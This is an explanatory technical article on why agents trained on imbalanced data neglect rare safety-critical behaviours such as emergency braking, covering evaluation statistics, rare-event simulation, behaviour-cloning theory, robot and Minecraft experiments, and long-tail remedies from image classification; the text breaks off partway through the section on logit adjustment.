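# The Reliability of Rare Safety-Critical Behaviours in Agents Trained on Skewed Data

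## What counts as a rare safety-critical behaviour, and how is its reliability measured?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and takes actions that affect the situations it faces next. Examples include self-driving cars, robot arms, and language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. Their training data come mostly from ordinary operation, which is easy to record and contains few emergencies. A behaviour on which lives depend, such as braking hard for a child who runs into the road, may be very rare in the data or absent.

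People who build image classifiers faced a similar shortage earlier, because photo collections hold thousands of pictures of common things and only a handful of rare ones. They developed remedies, but whether these carry over from labelling pictures to acting in sequence depends on what is rare in an agent's data. Answering that question also requires a measure of success that rare failures noticeably affect.

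### How agents learn

The learned function at the core of an agent is its policy. It takes what the agent observes, the state s, and returns an action a or a probability for each possible action, written π(a | s). Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, set out the standard way to train one from examples. A person performs the task, and each demonstration becomes a sequence of state-action pairs. Behaviour cloning then adjusts the network's weights so that the policy gives a high probability to whatever the person did. With N recorded pairs, training drives down the loss

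L = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

in which every pair counts equally. A pair from an empty road has the same weight as a pair from the half-second before a collision.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of demonstrated actions. It tries actions and receives a number for how well they went, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more probable. Developers often use imitation and reinforcement learning in turn. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) examined two driving models, ReCogDrive and SimWAM, which first imitate human drivers and then go through reinforcement learning with a driving score as the reward.

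Most of these networks have two parts. The larger part turns the input into internal features, called the representation, and the rest turns those features into an output. In an image classifier, the output part is the final layer, usually a single linear map that gives each class a score. An agent has an action head instead, which can be much larger. Many recent agents are vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies built on a network already trained on images and text. Their heads, as Theodoridis and colleagues describe them, range from small multilayer networks to full generative models, and some VLAs have no separate head and express actions as tokens, the units a language model outputs. A car may fail to brake because the features contain no information about the pedestrian, or because the head does not turn that information into braking.

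### Rare situations, rare actions and rare tasks

Researchers call data long-tailed when a few kinds of example (the head) are common and many kinds (the tail) are rare. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, object that engineers use the phrase "long-tail challenge" without defining it. They argue that the problem is difficult because dangerous moments are so rare among the enormous number of moments possible on a road, whatever the exact shape of the distribution. For an agent, one also has to ask whether the situation, the action or the whole task is rare.

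A rare situation is an unusual observation, and it does not always require an unusual response. A driver may pass something they have never seen before by staying in the lane and slowing slightly. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a driving dataset from Waymo, collects rare scenes, with a frequency below 0.03% in daily driving. It holds 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all. If that frequency is a share of driving time, those 12 hours represent at least 40,000 hours on the road. Theodoridis and colleagues note that the scenes were chosen because they were rare, not because they demanded an immediate reaction.

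A rare action is an output that seldom occurs, even if the input that calls for it is common. Hard braking is a rare action even when the obstacle is a stationary car, which drivers see every day. Theodoridis and colleagues use this difference between rare actions and rare scenes to argue that, although nobody can list every scene that might arise, those scenes demand a much smaller set of behaviours, which a developer could cover deliberately. This approach depends on the agent recognising an unfamiliar obstacle as an obstacle, and their evidence for that comes from retraining a single model.

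A rare task is a whole assignment with few demonstrations. Parekh and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to tidy a desk. If people often show it how to open a drawer but only occasionally how to move a slider, the arm may learn to open the drawer but struggle with the slider. The slider task need not involve any unusual motion. Approaching and grasping look much the same in both tasks, and data are scarce only for the steps where the tasks differ.

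A behaviour is rare and safety-critical if it is the right response in only a small share of the agent's steps and leaving it out does serious harm. Counting can establish the first condition, but the second takes a judgement about consequences. Parekh and colleagues describe demonstrations that consist mostly of motion towards a goal, with a few pairs in which the person steers round an obstacle. The safety of the whole movement depends on those few pairs. But rarity alone does not make an example valuable. Parekh and colleagues also allow for a demonstrator who sometimes moves right although the object lies on the left. Such pairs may be just as scarce as the obstacle-avoiding ones, so a method that favours whatever is rare would favour the mistakes too.

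### Why overall accuracy hides the failure

Suppose a driving agent makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and hard braking is the right choice in 36 of them. An agent that never brakes hard is right in the other 35,964, so it is 99.9% accurate even though it hits everything it should have braked hard for.

The conditional success rate reveals this. It is the share of situations requiring a behaviour in which the agent carries it out successfully, and it is zero for the agent that never brakes hard. On its own, though, it is as easy to satisfy as accuracy, because an agent that brakes hard at every step scores 100%. It therefore has to be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of situations *not* requiring the behaviour in which the agent does it anyway. The table counts each step as one situation.

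| Agent | Accuracy | Conditional success rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes hard | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Always brakes hard | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Brakes in 27 of the 36 steps, and wrongly in 360 others | 99.0% | 75% | 1% |

Only the last agent could be useful, yet it is less accurate than the agent that never brakes. Its false alarms are still a serious defect. It brakes hard in one per cent of the 35,964 steps where braking is unwarranted, which is about 360 steps. That is ten times the number of steps in which braking was right, so more than nine in ten of its hard brakings are unwarranted. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) stress that both kinds of error matter, because missed alarms let accidents through and false alarms make a system too cautious to use. They use recall,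 the share of dangerous cases that a predictor catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine. Precision falls as dangerous cases become rarer, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same, so a precision figure means little unless the frequency of dangerous cases is also given.

Current driving systems show the kind of gap that the example suggests. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) took two driving policies with high scores on Bench2Drive, a simulation test, and ran them through 100 further scenarios with road works, jaywalking pedestrians and road users hidden from view. LEAD's driving score fell from 94.70 to 39.95, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00. The faults included late or absent braking for pedestrians, red-light violations and poor understanding of road works, so the fall in score does not measure braking alone. Calculating a conditional success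 rate for braking would require counting the scenes that called for braking and how many of them had a stop in time.

"Successfully" also needs a definition. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that a collision rate alone does not distinguish an agent that ignores a hazard from one that reacts too weakly or too late. They therefore also record the speed at contact and compare each scene with an otherwise identical one without the hazard.

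### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the agent now meets n emergencies and handles every one. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero, since an agent that fails with probability p gets through n independent trials unscathed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

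because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Three hundred clean trials therefore support the claim "below about 1%" and nothing stronger. A claim of 0.1% takes 3,000, and one of 0.01% takes 30,000. One failure among the 300 already lifts the bound to about 1.6%.

This "rule of three" has been used longest in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in that field, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. With only ten trials and no events, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. The guide also warns against concluding that a drug is harmless because no harm was observed, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. That question is also useful when testing agents,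 because a test that logs only collisions will pass a car that stopped a few centimetres from a pedestrian.

Independence is the condition that test designers break most easily. The 36 braking steps in the running example last 3.6 seconds in total. A car takes roughly that long to stop from 100 km/h at 8 m/s², a common estimate for the hardest braking on a dry road. All 36 steps may therefore belong to one emergency, which counts as one trial however many decisions it contains. At one emergency an hour, 300 trials take 300 hours of driving. The trials must also resemble the conditions the claim covers, since 300 daylight stops without a failure do not bound the failure rate at night.

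Deaths are far rarer. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their argument, Liu and Feng (2022) put the rate for human drivers at about one fatality per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher.

### Reaching rarer failures

A simulator makes trials easier to run, but measuring a rare failure rate by plain repetition still takes too many of them. Suppose a tester runs N independent simulations, each with failure probability p, and counts the failures. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of the estimated failure rate as (1 − p)/(pN), so for a given relative precision, the number of runs must grow in proportion to 1/p when p is small. A standard error of about 10% of the true rate takes some 100/p runs,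 or a hundred million for a failure rate of one in a million.

Importance sampling avoids this problem by making dangerous events more common in testing than in reality, then correcting for the difference. The tester draws scenes from a distorted distribution q instead of the true one, P, and gives each failure the weight P(x)/q(x). If simulated pedestrians step out a hundred times as often as real ones, a resulting failure counts as one hundredth of a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mentions autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance as applications, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of probabilities down to 10⁻⁵ on numerical examples. The difficulty is choosing q. Estimates become unstable when failures take several unconnected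 forms, a problem that *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) addresses. The variance can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, which, according to Liu and Feng, is why most such vehicle tests were limited to short scenes with few road users. One response was to train the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that virtual vehicles trained this way made testing thousands of times faster.

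Sequential Monte Carlo estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, as a product of larger probabilities, each the chance of reaching the next stage from the last. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to measure runaway output, which they defined as a response of 20,000 tokens or more. Their program turns random numbers into prompts, so that every prompt has a definite probability. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% that drew the longest responses, those above 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to these prompts, kept only the new prompts whose responses stayed above that threshold, and repeated the process. The threshold rose to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118, after which about a third of the responses in the last set reached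 20,000. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 gives a probability of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with the same number of evaluations would have found about one such response.

In four configurations where Eshra and colleagues could also sample directly, the average estimate from five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim no accuracy for probabilities much smaller than those they could check. The prompts are also artificial, and some estimates changed by up to a factor of a hundred when the researchers replaced the small model whose vocabulary shapes the prompts. The estimates depend on both the model and the chosen prompts, and they do not measure how often users would see the behaviour.

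### The curse of rarity

Rarity makes a behaviour harder to learn as well as harder to test. Training adjusts a network's weights along the gradient, the direction that most improves its objective, and estimates that direction from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng use "curse of rarity" for the problem that arises when few of the examples carry information about safety and the number of possible scenes is vast.

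Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the expected gradient. Let Y be the gradient from a single example, and divide all examples into an ordinary set A and a critical set B. Suppose the ordinary examples cancel out, so that they contribute zero to the expected gradient. Then averaging Y over the whole batch gives the same expected result as averaging it with every ordinary example set to zero. If the squared size of Y also does not depend on whether an example is critical, the variance of the first estimate is at least 10ʳ times that of the second, where r = −log₁₀ P(B) is the rarity. Hard braking in the running example has P(B) = 0.001 and r = 3, so the ordinary steps increase the variance at least a thousandfold. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but because r is a logarithm, 10ʳ is just 1/P(B), the same factor that makes plain simulation need so many runs.

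It is less clear how far the theorem applies to behaviour cloning. Liu and Feng illustrate it with the training of adversarial traffic for safety tests, where the network learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. They expect the assumption about squared gradients to hold best at the start of training, when the weights are random. At that stage, however, a network that imitates drivers is learning from ordinary examples how to steer and keep its distance, so the average contribution of those examples is not zero. Liu and Feng present both assumptions as conveniences for a clean proof, which is fair, but it means the thousandfold figure is an illustration for such an agent rather than a prediction.

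Two of their other points do not depend on the theorem. First, a safer agent encounters fewer critical events, so each improvement leaves less data for the next one. Second, according to the 2022 version, training needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to compare the manoeuvres that failed with those that worked.

Liu and Feng also wrote in 2024 that the remedies designed for image classification usually handle fewer than a thousand common examples for each rare one, while the ratio in safety-critical perception on the road often exceeds a million to one. The running example, at 999 to 1, is at the edge of the range they considered manageable.

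## Why does ordinary training neglect behaviours that are seldom shown?

Behaviour cloning weights every recorded step equally, so a behaviour affects training in proportion to how often people demonstrate it. A derivation by Parekh and colleagues shows how a robot's policy can therefore score well overall while failing at a rare behaviour, though it does not show that every policy will.

### How the loss divides between behaviours

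Suppose the demonstrations contain k behaviours, each with its own set of states. A driver cruises when the road is clear, for example, and brakes when something blocks it. Let ρᵢ be the share of recorded pairs that belong to behaviour i, and Lᵢ the average loss on those pairs. The loss over the whole dataset is then

L = ρ₁L₁ + ρ₂L₂ + … + ρₖLₖ

Parekh and colleagues write each Lᵢ as a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the demonstrator's and is zero when they match. This divergence differs from the cloning loss only by a term that training cannot change, so the same policy minimises both.

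If cruising makes up 95% of the training data and braking 5%, a given improvement in cruising lowers the total loss 19 times as much as the same improvement in braking. This imbalance does little harm while the network can still improve at both, but when getting better at one makes the other worse, it leads training to favour cruising.

Parekh and colleagues illustrate that conflict with a policy that has a single adjustable number, θ. The state s is also a single number, and the policy's action follows a bell curve centred on θs. The demonstrator's actions under behaviour i follow a bell curve centred on θᵢs. In the KL divergence between two such curves, θ appears only in the squared distance between their centres. Training therefore minimises

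Σ ρᵢ E[s²] (θᵢ − θ)²

where E[s²] is the average of s² over the states of behaviour i. Parekh and colleagues assume that someone has rescaled the states so that this average is 1 for every behaviour. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

θ = ρ₁θ₁ + ρ₂θ₂ + … + ρₖθₖ

The learned parameter is the average of the behaviours' parameters, weighted by their shares of the data. Suppose cruising means no acceleration (θ₁ = 0) and braking means −8 m/s² in a state of typical size, s = 1 (θ₂ = −8). The learned value is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−8) = −0.4. A car with this policy slows gently all the time. This is a small fault on a clear road, but in an emergency the car brakes with a twentieth of the force required, which is fatal.

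Weighting clear and blocked roads equally would not fix this policy, because θ would be −4 and the car would brake at half strength whether or not anything was in the way. The policy averages the two behaviours because a single parameter has to produce both. With separate parameters for clear and blocked roads, training would set them to 0 and −8, whatever the share of each in the data. Neural networks fall between these extremes, because their behaviours share many weights but a large network can usually keep different situations apart.

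### What a low total loss permits

For networks in general, Parekh and colleagues offer a bound. None of the terms in the total loss can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and

Lᵢ ≤ L / ρᵢ

Suppose training ends with a total loss of L = 0.05. The loss on cruising can then be at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, while the loss on braking can be as high as 0.05/0.05 = 1. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, a loss of 0.053 corresponds to giving the right action a probability of about 95%, and a loss of 1 to about 37%. For a behaviour that makes up a thousandth of the data, the loss can be as high as a thousand times the total loss.

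This is a worst case, which arises only if the policy has learned cruising perfectly and all the remaining loss falls on braking. If the loss is spread evenly, both behaviours have a loss of 0.05. A total loss of zero means the policy has matched the demonstrator on every training example. The bound shows that a low total loss is weak evidence about a rare behaviour, but it does not predict how well any particular network will learn that behaviour.

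Training can nevertheless come close to the worst case, even with unlimited data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for regression, where a learner predicts a number and its loss is the squared error. They assumed that no function available to the learner fits the truth exactly. For example, one function might be off by 0.1 everywhere, a squared error of 0.01, while another is perfect on 95% of the data and off by about 0.45 on the remaining 5%, where its squared error is 0.2. Both average about 0.01, and if the second average is even slightly lower, training selects the function that fails on the rare part. Its squared error there is 20 times that of the alternative, which is 1/ρ for ρ = 0.05. Limited data add a further error that can also grow with 1/ρ but shrinks as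 the dataset grows.

Equal weighting works better if the model can represent the right action in every situation. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved for a broad class of models that, under this condition and with enough data, no other method beats equal weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Rare situations can still be harder to learn. If only the braking examples carry information about the parameters that control braking, the error grows with 1/ρ, but it grows less if ordinary driving examples also carry that information. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models come close to meeting their condition. But their main theorem also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is generally not true of deep networks.

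A model that can represent a rare behaviour may still be slow to learn it. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this with a linear classifier on random inputs, where the k-th most common class has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Plain gradient descent makes less progress on the rare classes than Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight. Imbalance alone does not cause the delay, because gradient descent fits all the classes quickly when the inputs are nearly orthogonal and learning one example hardly affects the others.

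### Fewer demonstrations, lower success

Parekh and colleagues tested the effect of imbalanced data in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a seven-jointed robot arm. In the picking task, the arm had to lift a red block from the left, middle or right of the table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position. The imbalanced ones had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the other two, which kept the total at 63. In the opening task, the arm had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a slider if it was off. For this task, the researchers compared training on 15 demonstrations of each behaviour with training on 10 of one and 20 of the other.

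Policies were trained on each dataset ten times, and success was measured over 100 attempts. All five behaviours did significantly worse when they were under-represented. The t-values, which compare a difference with its uncertainty, ran from −2.3 to −2.9 for the three block positions and were −3.7 for the slider and −6.7 for the drawer. They indicate how firmly the experiment established each drop but are a poor guide to its size. The evidence was stronger for the slider and drawer, the two behaviours in the opening task, although the imbalance there was only two to one. One possible reason is that a single bulb distinguishes these two behaviours and a network can easily miss it, but the experiment did not vary this cue.

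Keeping the total number of demonstrations constant does not isolate the effect of a behaviour's share. A block position that fell from 21 demonstrations to 9 also lost more than half its examples and some of the variety the network could learn from. The share itself still seems to matter, because in a later test, simply repeating the scarce demonstrations made most behaviours perform as well as they did with balanced training. Most emergencies also make up a far smaller share of the data than the 14% and 33% tested here.

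A robot study from October 2026 lets us roughly separate the two effects. In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on ten simulated tasks. One dataset had 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task, while the other ranged from 46 demonstrations of the most common task to 5 of the rarest.

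| Task | Demonstrations | Share of dataset | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside the plate | 46 → 46 | 11% → 30% | 57% → 68% |
| Bowl on the cookie box | 45 → 19 | 10% → 12% | 73% → 62% |
| Ketchup into the basket | 42 → 15 | 10% → 10% | 50% → 55% |
| Wine bottle onto the rack | 38 → 5 | 9% → 3% | 26% → 0% |

The task with the bowl beside the plate kept all its demonstrations, and performance improved as its share of the data rose. The task with the bowl on the cookie box lost more than half of its demonstrations, and performance fell even though its share rose slightly. A task's share of the data and its number of demonstrations therefore both seem to matter, but the ketchup task lost nearly two thirds of its demonstrations without any drop in performance. These are single tasks in a mixture where everything changed at once, so they don't show how much each factor contributes.

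### Rarity as prior odds

Even a network that fits its data perfectly can give a rare action a low probability, and it may be right to do so. Training on the cloning loss pushes the policy towards the proportion of demonstrators who took each action in situations that look like the present one. Bayes' rule splits that proportion into two factors:

odds of braking, given s = (prior odds of braking) × P(s | brake) / P(s | no brake)

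The prior odds come from how often drivers brake. The ratio on the right measures the evidence as how many times more likely the observation s is at a step where the driver brakes than at one where the driver doesn't. If braking occurs in one step out of 1,000, the prior odds are 1 to 999. An observation 100 times more likely under "brake" raises the odds to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. An observation 10,000 times more likely raises the probability to about 91%.

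| Evidence for braking | Probability if 1 step in 1,000 is braking | Probability if half the steps are braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times likelier | 1% | 91% |
| 100 times likelier | 9% | 99% |
| 1,000 times likelier | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 times likelier | 91% | 99.99% |

A 9% probability of braking correctly predicts what a driver in the dataset would do, and collecting more data with the same proportions will not change it. But if the agent always takes the most likely action, it will not brake, which is dangerous. The cloning loss does not weight mistakes by how serious they are. If failing to brake is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly, the agent should brake whenever the probability exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Logit adjustment, a remedy from image classification, instead corrects the scores for the frequency of each class.

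Rarity therefore does the most harm where the evidence is ambiguous. *A meta-algorithm for classification using random recursive tree ensembles* (2020), a work on particle physics, illustrates this with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. Changing the prior moves the best dividing line a long way when the centres are one standard deviation apart, but hardly at all when they are four apart. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the classifier that makes the fewest errors practically never chooses the rare class at one standard deviation. Even at four, it recognises only about 61% of the rare examples, compared with 98% at even odds.

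Experiments on artificial data are consistent with this account. In *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020), accuracy fell more steeply as classes overlapped more if the classes were also imbalanced. *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) found that a larger training set helped a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, cope with imbalance but was unlikely to help much when overlap was high. So a driving dataset ten times as large might teach an agent to brake for a pedestrian in plain view but do little to teach it to brake for one half hidden in the dark.

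Chen and colleagues examined ambiguity directly in a robot policy. They placed one object to the left of a container and another to the right, and told the policy which one to pick up. They kept the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and reduced those for the other until the ratio reached 20 to 1. Then they asked for the rarer object and measured what share of the policy's probability for sideways movement went towards the common one. This share rose with the imbalance, and rose further when they masked the parts of the image most relevant to the task. Swapping which object was common reversed the preference, so a built-in bias towards one side cannot explain it.

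The policy defaulted to the common action when it had less information, as Bayes' rule predicts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, in their design, the number of rare demonstrations shrinks as the imbalance grows. A masked image may also look unlike anything in the training data, which could itself disturb the policy.

### The evidence from Minecraft

Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools, offers a test with much rarer actions. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) trained agents on recordings of human play for the 2019 MineRL competition. The goal was to obtain a diamond, which requires a long chain of tools. At each decision, the agent received a small image and a list of its possessions, and made ten separate choices, such as whether to move forward, what to craft and what to place on the ground.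 Players used the attack action, which also chops wood and mines stone, in about half of the recorded steps, but crafted a wooden pickaxe in only 0.01% of them.

Kanervisto and colleagues expected the network to favour common actions and neglect the rest. They recorded three trained agents over 20 games and examined the probability of each action only at moments when it was possible. Crafting a wooden pickaxe consistently had a probability above 50%. Crafting and placing a crafting table, the workbench on which players make most tools, were less dependable. Their probabilities were below 60% in 99% of the possible moments and never exceeded 80%. The agents reliably gathered wood and made the table, but they rarely placed it, even when they needed it to continue.

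Frequency cannot explain this difference, because every placing action was more common in the recordings than crafting a wooden pickaxe. Bayes' rule provides a possible explanation, which Kanervisto and colleagues did not test. A player can make the pickaxe only with the right materials and a table nearby. If most players make it as soon as they can, these conditions occur together almost exclusively just before the action, so their presence is strong enough evidence to outweigh prior odds of about 1 to 10,000. The network also had a direct connection from the player's inventory to its outputs, which made such evidence easy to use. By contrast, a player carrying a table may walk some way before placing it. Many moments therefore look suitable for placing the table, but in most of them the recorded player did something else.

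Hard-coding the crafting actions raised the three agents' scores by 30%, 37% and 92%, all statistically significant. This shows that failures in a few rare actions were holding the agents back. Kanervisto and colleagues had also tried giving rare actions more weight in the loss, and discarding samples that contained only common actions. Neither method improved the results, but the researchers give no figures for these trials, and scores were noisy enough to hide a modest benefit. In one comparison, the average reward varied from 9.5 to 13.1 depending only on when training stopped.

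Other cloned agents did better with the same competition's data. *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020) describes an improved version of the entry that came second. The best agent made a stone pickaxe in 82% of games, so it must also have placed a table and made a wooden pickaxe in at least that many. It had no special weighting for rare actions, but it had extra recordings of tree-chopping and chose from a single list of 130 combined actions instead of making ten separate choices. Nobody has isolated which difference between the two systems made table placement more reliable. The agent made an iron pickaxe, a later step in the chain, in only about 1% of games.

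Performance also depended on how the agent turned probabilities into actions. Both teams had their agents draw each action at random according to its probability. When Amiranashvili and colleagues made theirs always take the most likely action, performance fell sharply. Under that rule, an agent never takes an action that always ranks below another. With random drawing at five decisions a second, an action whose probability stays at 10% has a 93% chance of occurring within five seconds. A five-second delay hardly matters when placing a table, but it is too long when braking for a child.

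Agents have since reached the diamond from recorded play alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports the first, Dreamer 4. It imitated players and then practised by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulation of the game, so its success does not show that cloning alone solved the problem. Developers of game-playing agents still correct for rare actions by hand. In the human recordings used to train *Player-1* (2026), left mouse clicks make up less than 1% of valid inputs. Its developers sort the recorded steps into overlapping pools by type of action. They draw equally often from each pool of keyboard or mouse actions, and a tenth as often from the pool for everything else, including waiting.

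## What does giving rare classes more weight do in image classification?

Kanervisto and colleagues saw no benefit from giving rare actions more weight in Minecraft. The idea comes from classification, where its effect is easier to measure. Researchers often start from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They delete images so that class sizes fall exponentially. The imbalance factor is the ratio of the largest class's size to the smallest's. At a factor of 100, the classes in CIFAR-10 range from 5,000 images to 50, and those in CIFAR-100 from 500 to 5.

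The test set still has the same number of images in each class, so overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class. A method can therefore raise overall accuracy by gaining more on rare classes than it loses on common ones. Where classes are as unevenly distributed as in the training data, the same change can increase the total number of errors.

### Weights and repeated examples

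The simplest remedy multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its class. With N training images in C classes, nⱼ of them in class j, the inverse-frequency weight is

wⱼ = N / (C × nⱼ)

Weighting each image in inverse proportion to the size of its class gives every class the same total weight, N/C, where N is the number of images and C is the number of classes. At an imbalance factor of 100, an image from the rarest class counts 100 times as much as one from the most common. Re-sampling instead draws images from rare classes more often. Averaged over many batches, the two methods push the network in the same direction. However, large weights cause occasional large updates that can destabilise training, while re-sampling repeats the same few images, which encourages the network to memorise them.

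Neither balanced weights nor balanced sampling is reliable on its own. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested both at an imbalance factor of 100 in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*. Balanced weights raised accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by three on CIFAR-100, where balanced sampling did about as badly. The rarest CIFAR-100 class in this test has only five photographs, so heavy weights give the peculiarities of those five too much influence on what the network learns.

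Weighting the rare class helped more in a two-class problem with plenty of rare examples. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, removed 90% of the negative reviews from a collection of film reviews. A network with ordinary training recognised 29% of the negative reviews in the test and called 2.9% of the positive ones negative. Inverse-frequency weights raised these figures to 58% and 5.2%. Re-sampling did worse than weighting on both measures, at 54% and 7.1%.

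### Discounting near-duplicates

Inverse-frequency weights treat 5,000 images as 100 times as informative as 50. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that this exaggerates the difference, because many images in a large class nearly repeat one another. They suppose that a class contains M distinct prototypes. If the images so far cover E of them, the next image repeats a covered one with probability E/M and otherwise adds one to the count. Repeating this step n times gives the effective number of samples

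Eₙ = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (M − 1)/M

and the class-balanced loss weights each image by 1/Eₙ, where n is the size of its class. When β is 0, all classes have equal weights, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach inverse frequency. With β = 0.999, 5,000 images count as 993 and 50 count as 49, so an image from the smaller class has about 20 times the weight instead of 100.

In practice, β needs tuning. On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance factor of 100, the best result used β = 0.9999, which is close to inverse-frequency weighting, and raised accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6%. On CIFAR-100, the same β with the standard loss lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 34.0%. The best setting there was β = 0.9, which gives an image from the rarest class only 2.4 times the weight of one from the most common, and accuracy rose to 39.6%. Both best results also used focal loss, which shrinks the loss on examples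 the network already classifies well. Cui and colleagues tried 20 combinations of loss and β and reported the best, so part of the 1.3-point gain on CIFAR-100 may be luck.

### Wider margins and later weights

An alternative is to demand more confidence on rare classes. The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Cao and colleagues start from a bound on the balanced test error of a two-class problem, which is roughly proportional to

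1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the smallest margins in each class. Moving the boundary towards one class takes margin from it and gives the same amount to the other, so the sum γ₁ + γ₂ stays fixed. The bound is smallest when each margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4). A class with 50 examples should therefore have a margin about 3.2 times as wide as a class with 5,000.

Their loss, called LDAM, enforces this by subtracting a handicap Δᵢ from the score zᵢ of the correct class during training:

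loss = −log [ exp(zᵢ − Δᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ − Δᵢ) + Σ exp(zⱼ)) ], with Δᵢ = K / nᵢ^(1/4)

The sum runs over the other classes, and K is a constant to tune. The loss is low only when the network scores the correct class above the others by more than the handicap.

Cao and colleagues also changed when the weights apply. Under deferred re-weighting, the network trains with equal weights until the last planned cut in the learning rate, the size of each training step, and only then switches to inverse-frequency weights. They tested both ideas on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed collection of 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species:

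| Training on iNaturalist 2018 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.1% |
| Deferred weights only | 63.7% |
| Wider margins only | 64.6% |
| Both | 68.0% |

The effect of giving rare classes more weight can depend heavily on when in training the weights are applied. In a version of CIFAR-100 where half the classes had 500 images and half had five, class-balanced weights from the start cut accuracy from 38.6% to 21.3%, while wider margins with deferred weights raised it to 45.4%. To find out why, Cao and colleagues froze the networks' features before the learning-rate cut and trained a linear classifier on them with a large balanced dataset. The features from ordinary training worked better than those from re-weighting or re-sampling. Weighting rare classes early therefore seems to damage the features, although the researchers say they have no full theoretical explanation for why deferral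 works.

On the film reviews, the combination recognised 69% of negative reviews with a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. Both figures were better than with plain weighting, so the gain didn't come just from labelling more reviews negative.

### Correcting the scores for class frequency

Logit adjustment takes the answer from probability theory. A classifier's raw scores are called logits, and Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from what those scores estimate. If πⱼ is the share of class j in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

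P(j | x) ∝ P(x | j) × πⱼ

On a balanced test, all classes are equally common, and the best answer is the class with the largest P(x | j), which is proportional to P(j | x)/πⱼ. A well-trained network's score zⱼ equals the logarithm of P(j | x) plus a constant shared by all classes. Dividing by πⱼ therefore means subtracting its logarithm, and the rule is to choose the class with the largest

zⱼ − τ ln πⱼ

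with τ = 1 if the probabilities are accurate. The correction needs no further training.

Suppose a dataset contains 99% house cats and 1% lynxes, and the network gives a certain photograph a 10% chance of showing a lynx.

| | Cat | Lynx |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Network's probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Score (ln of the probability) | −0.11 | −2.30 |
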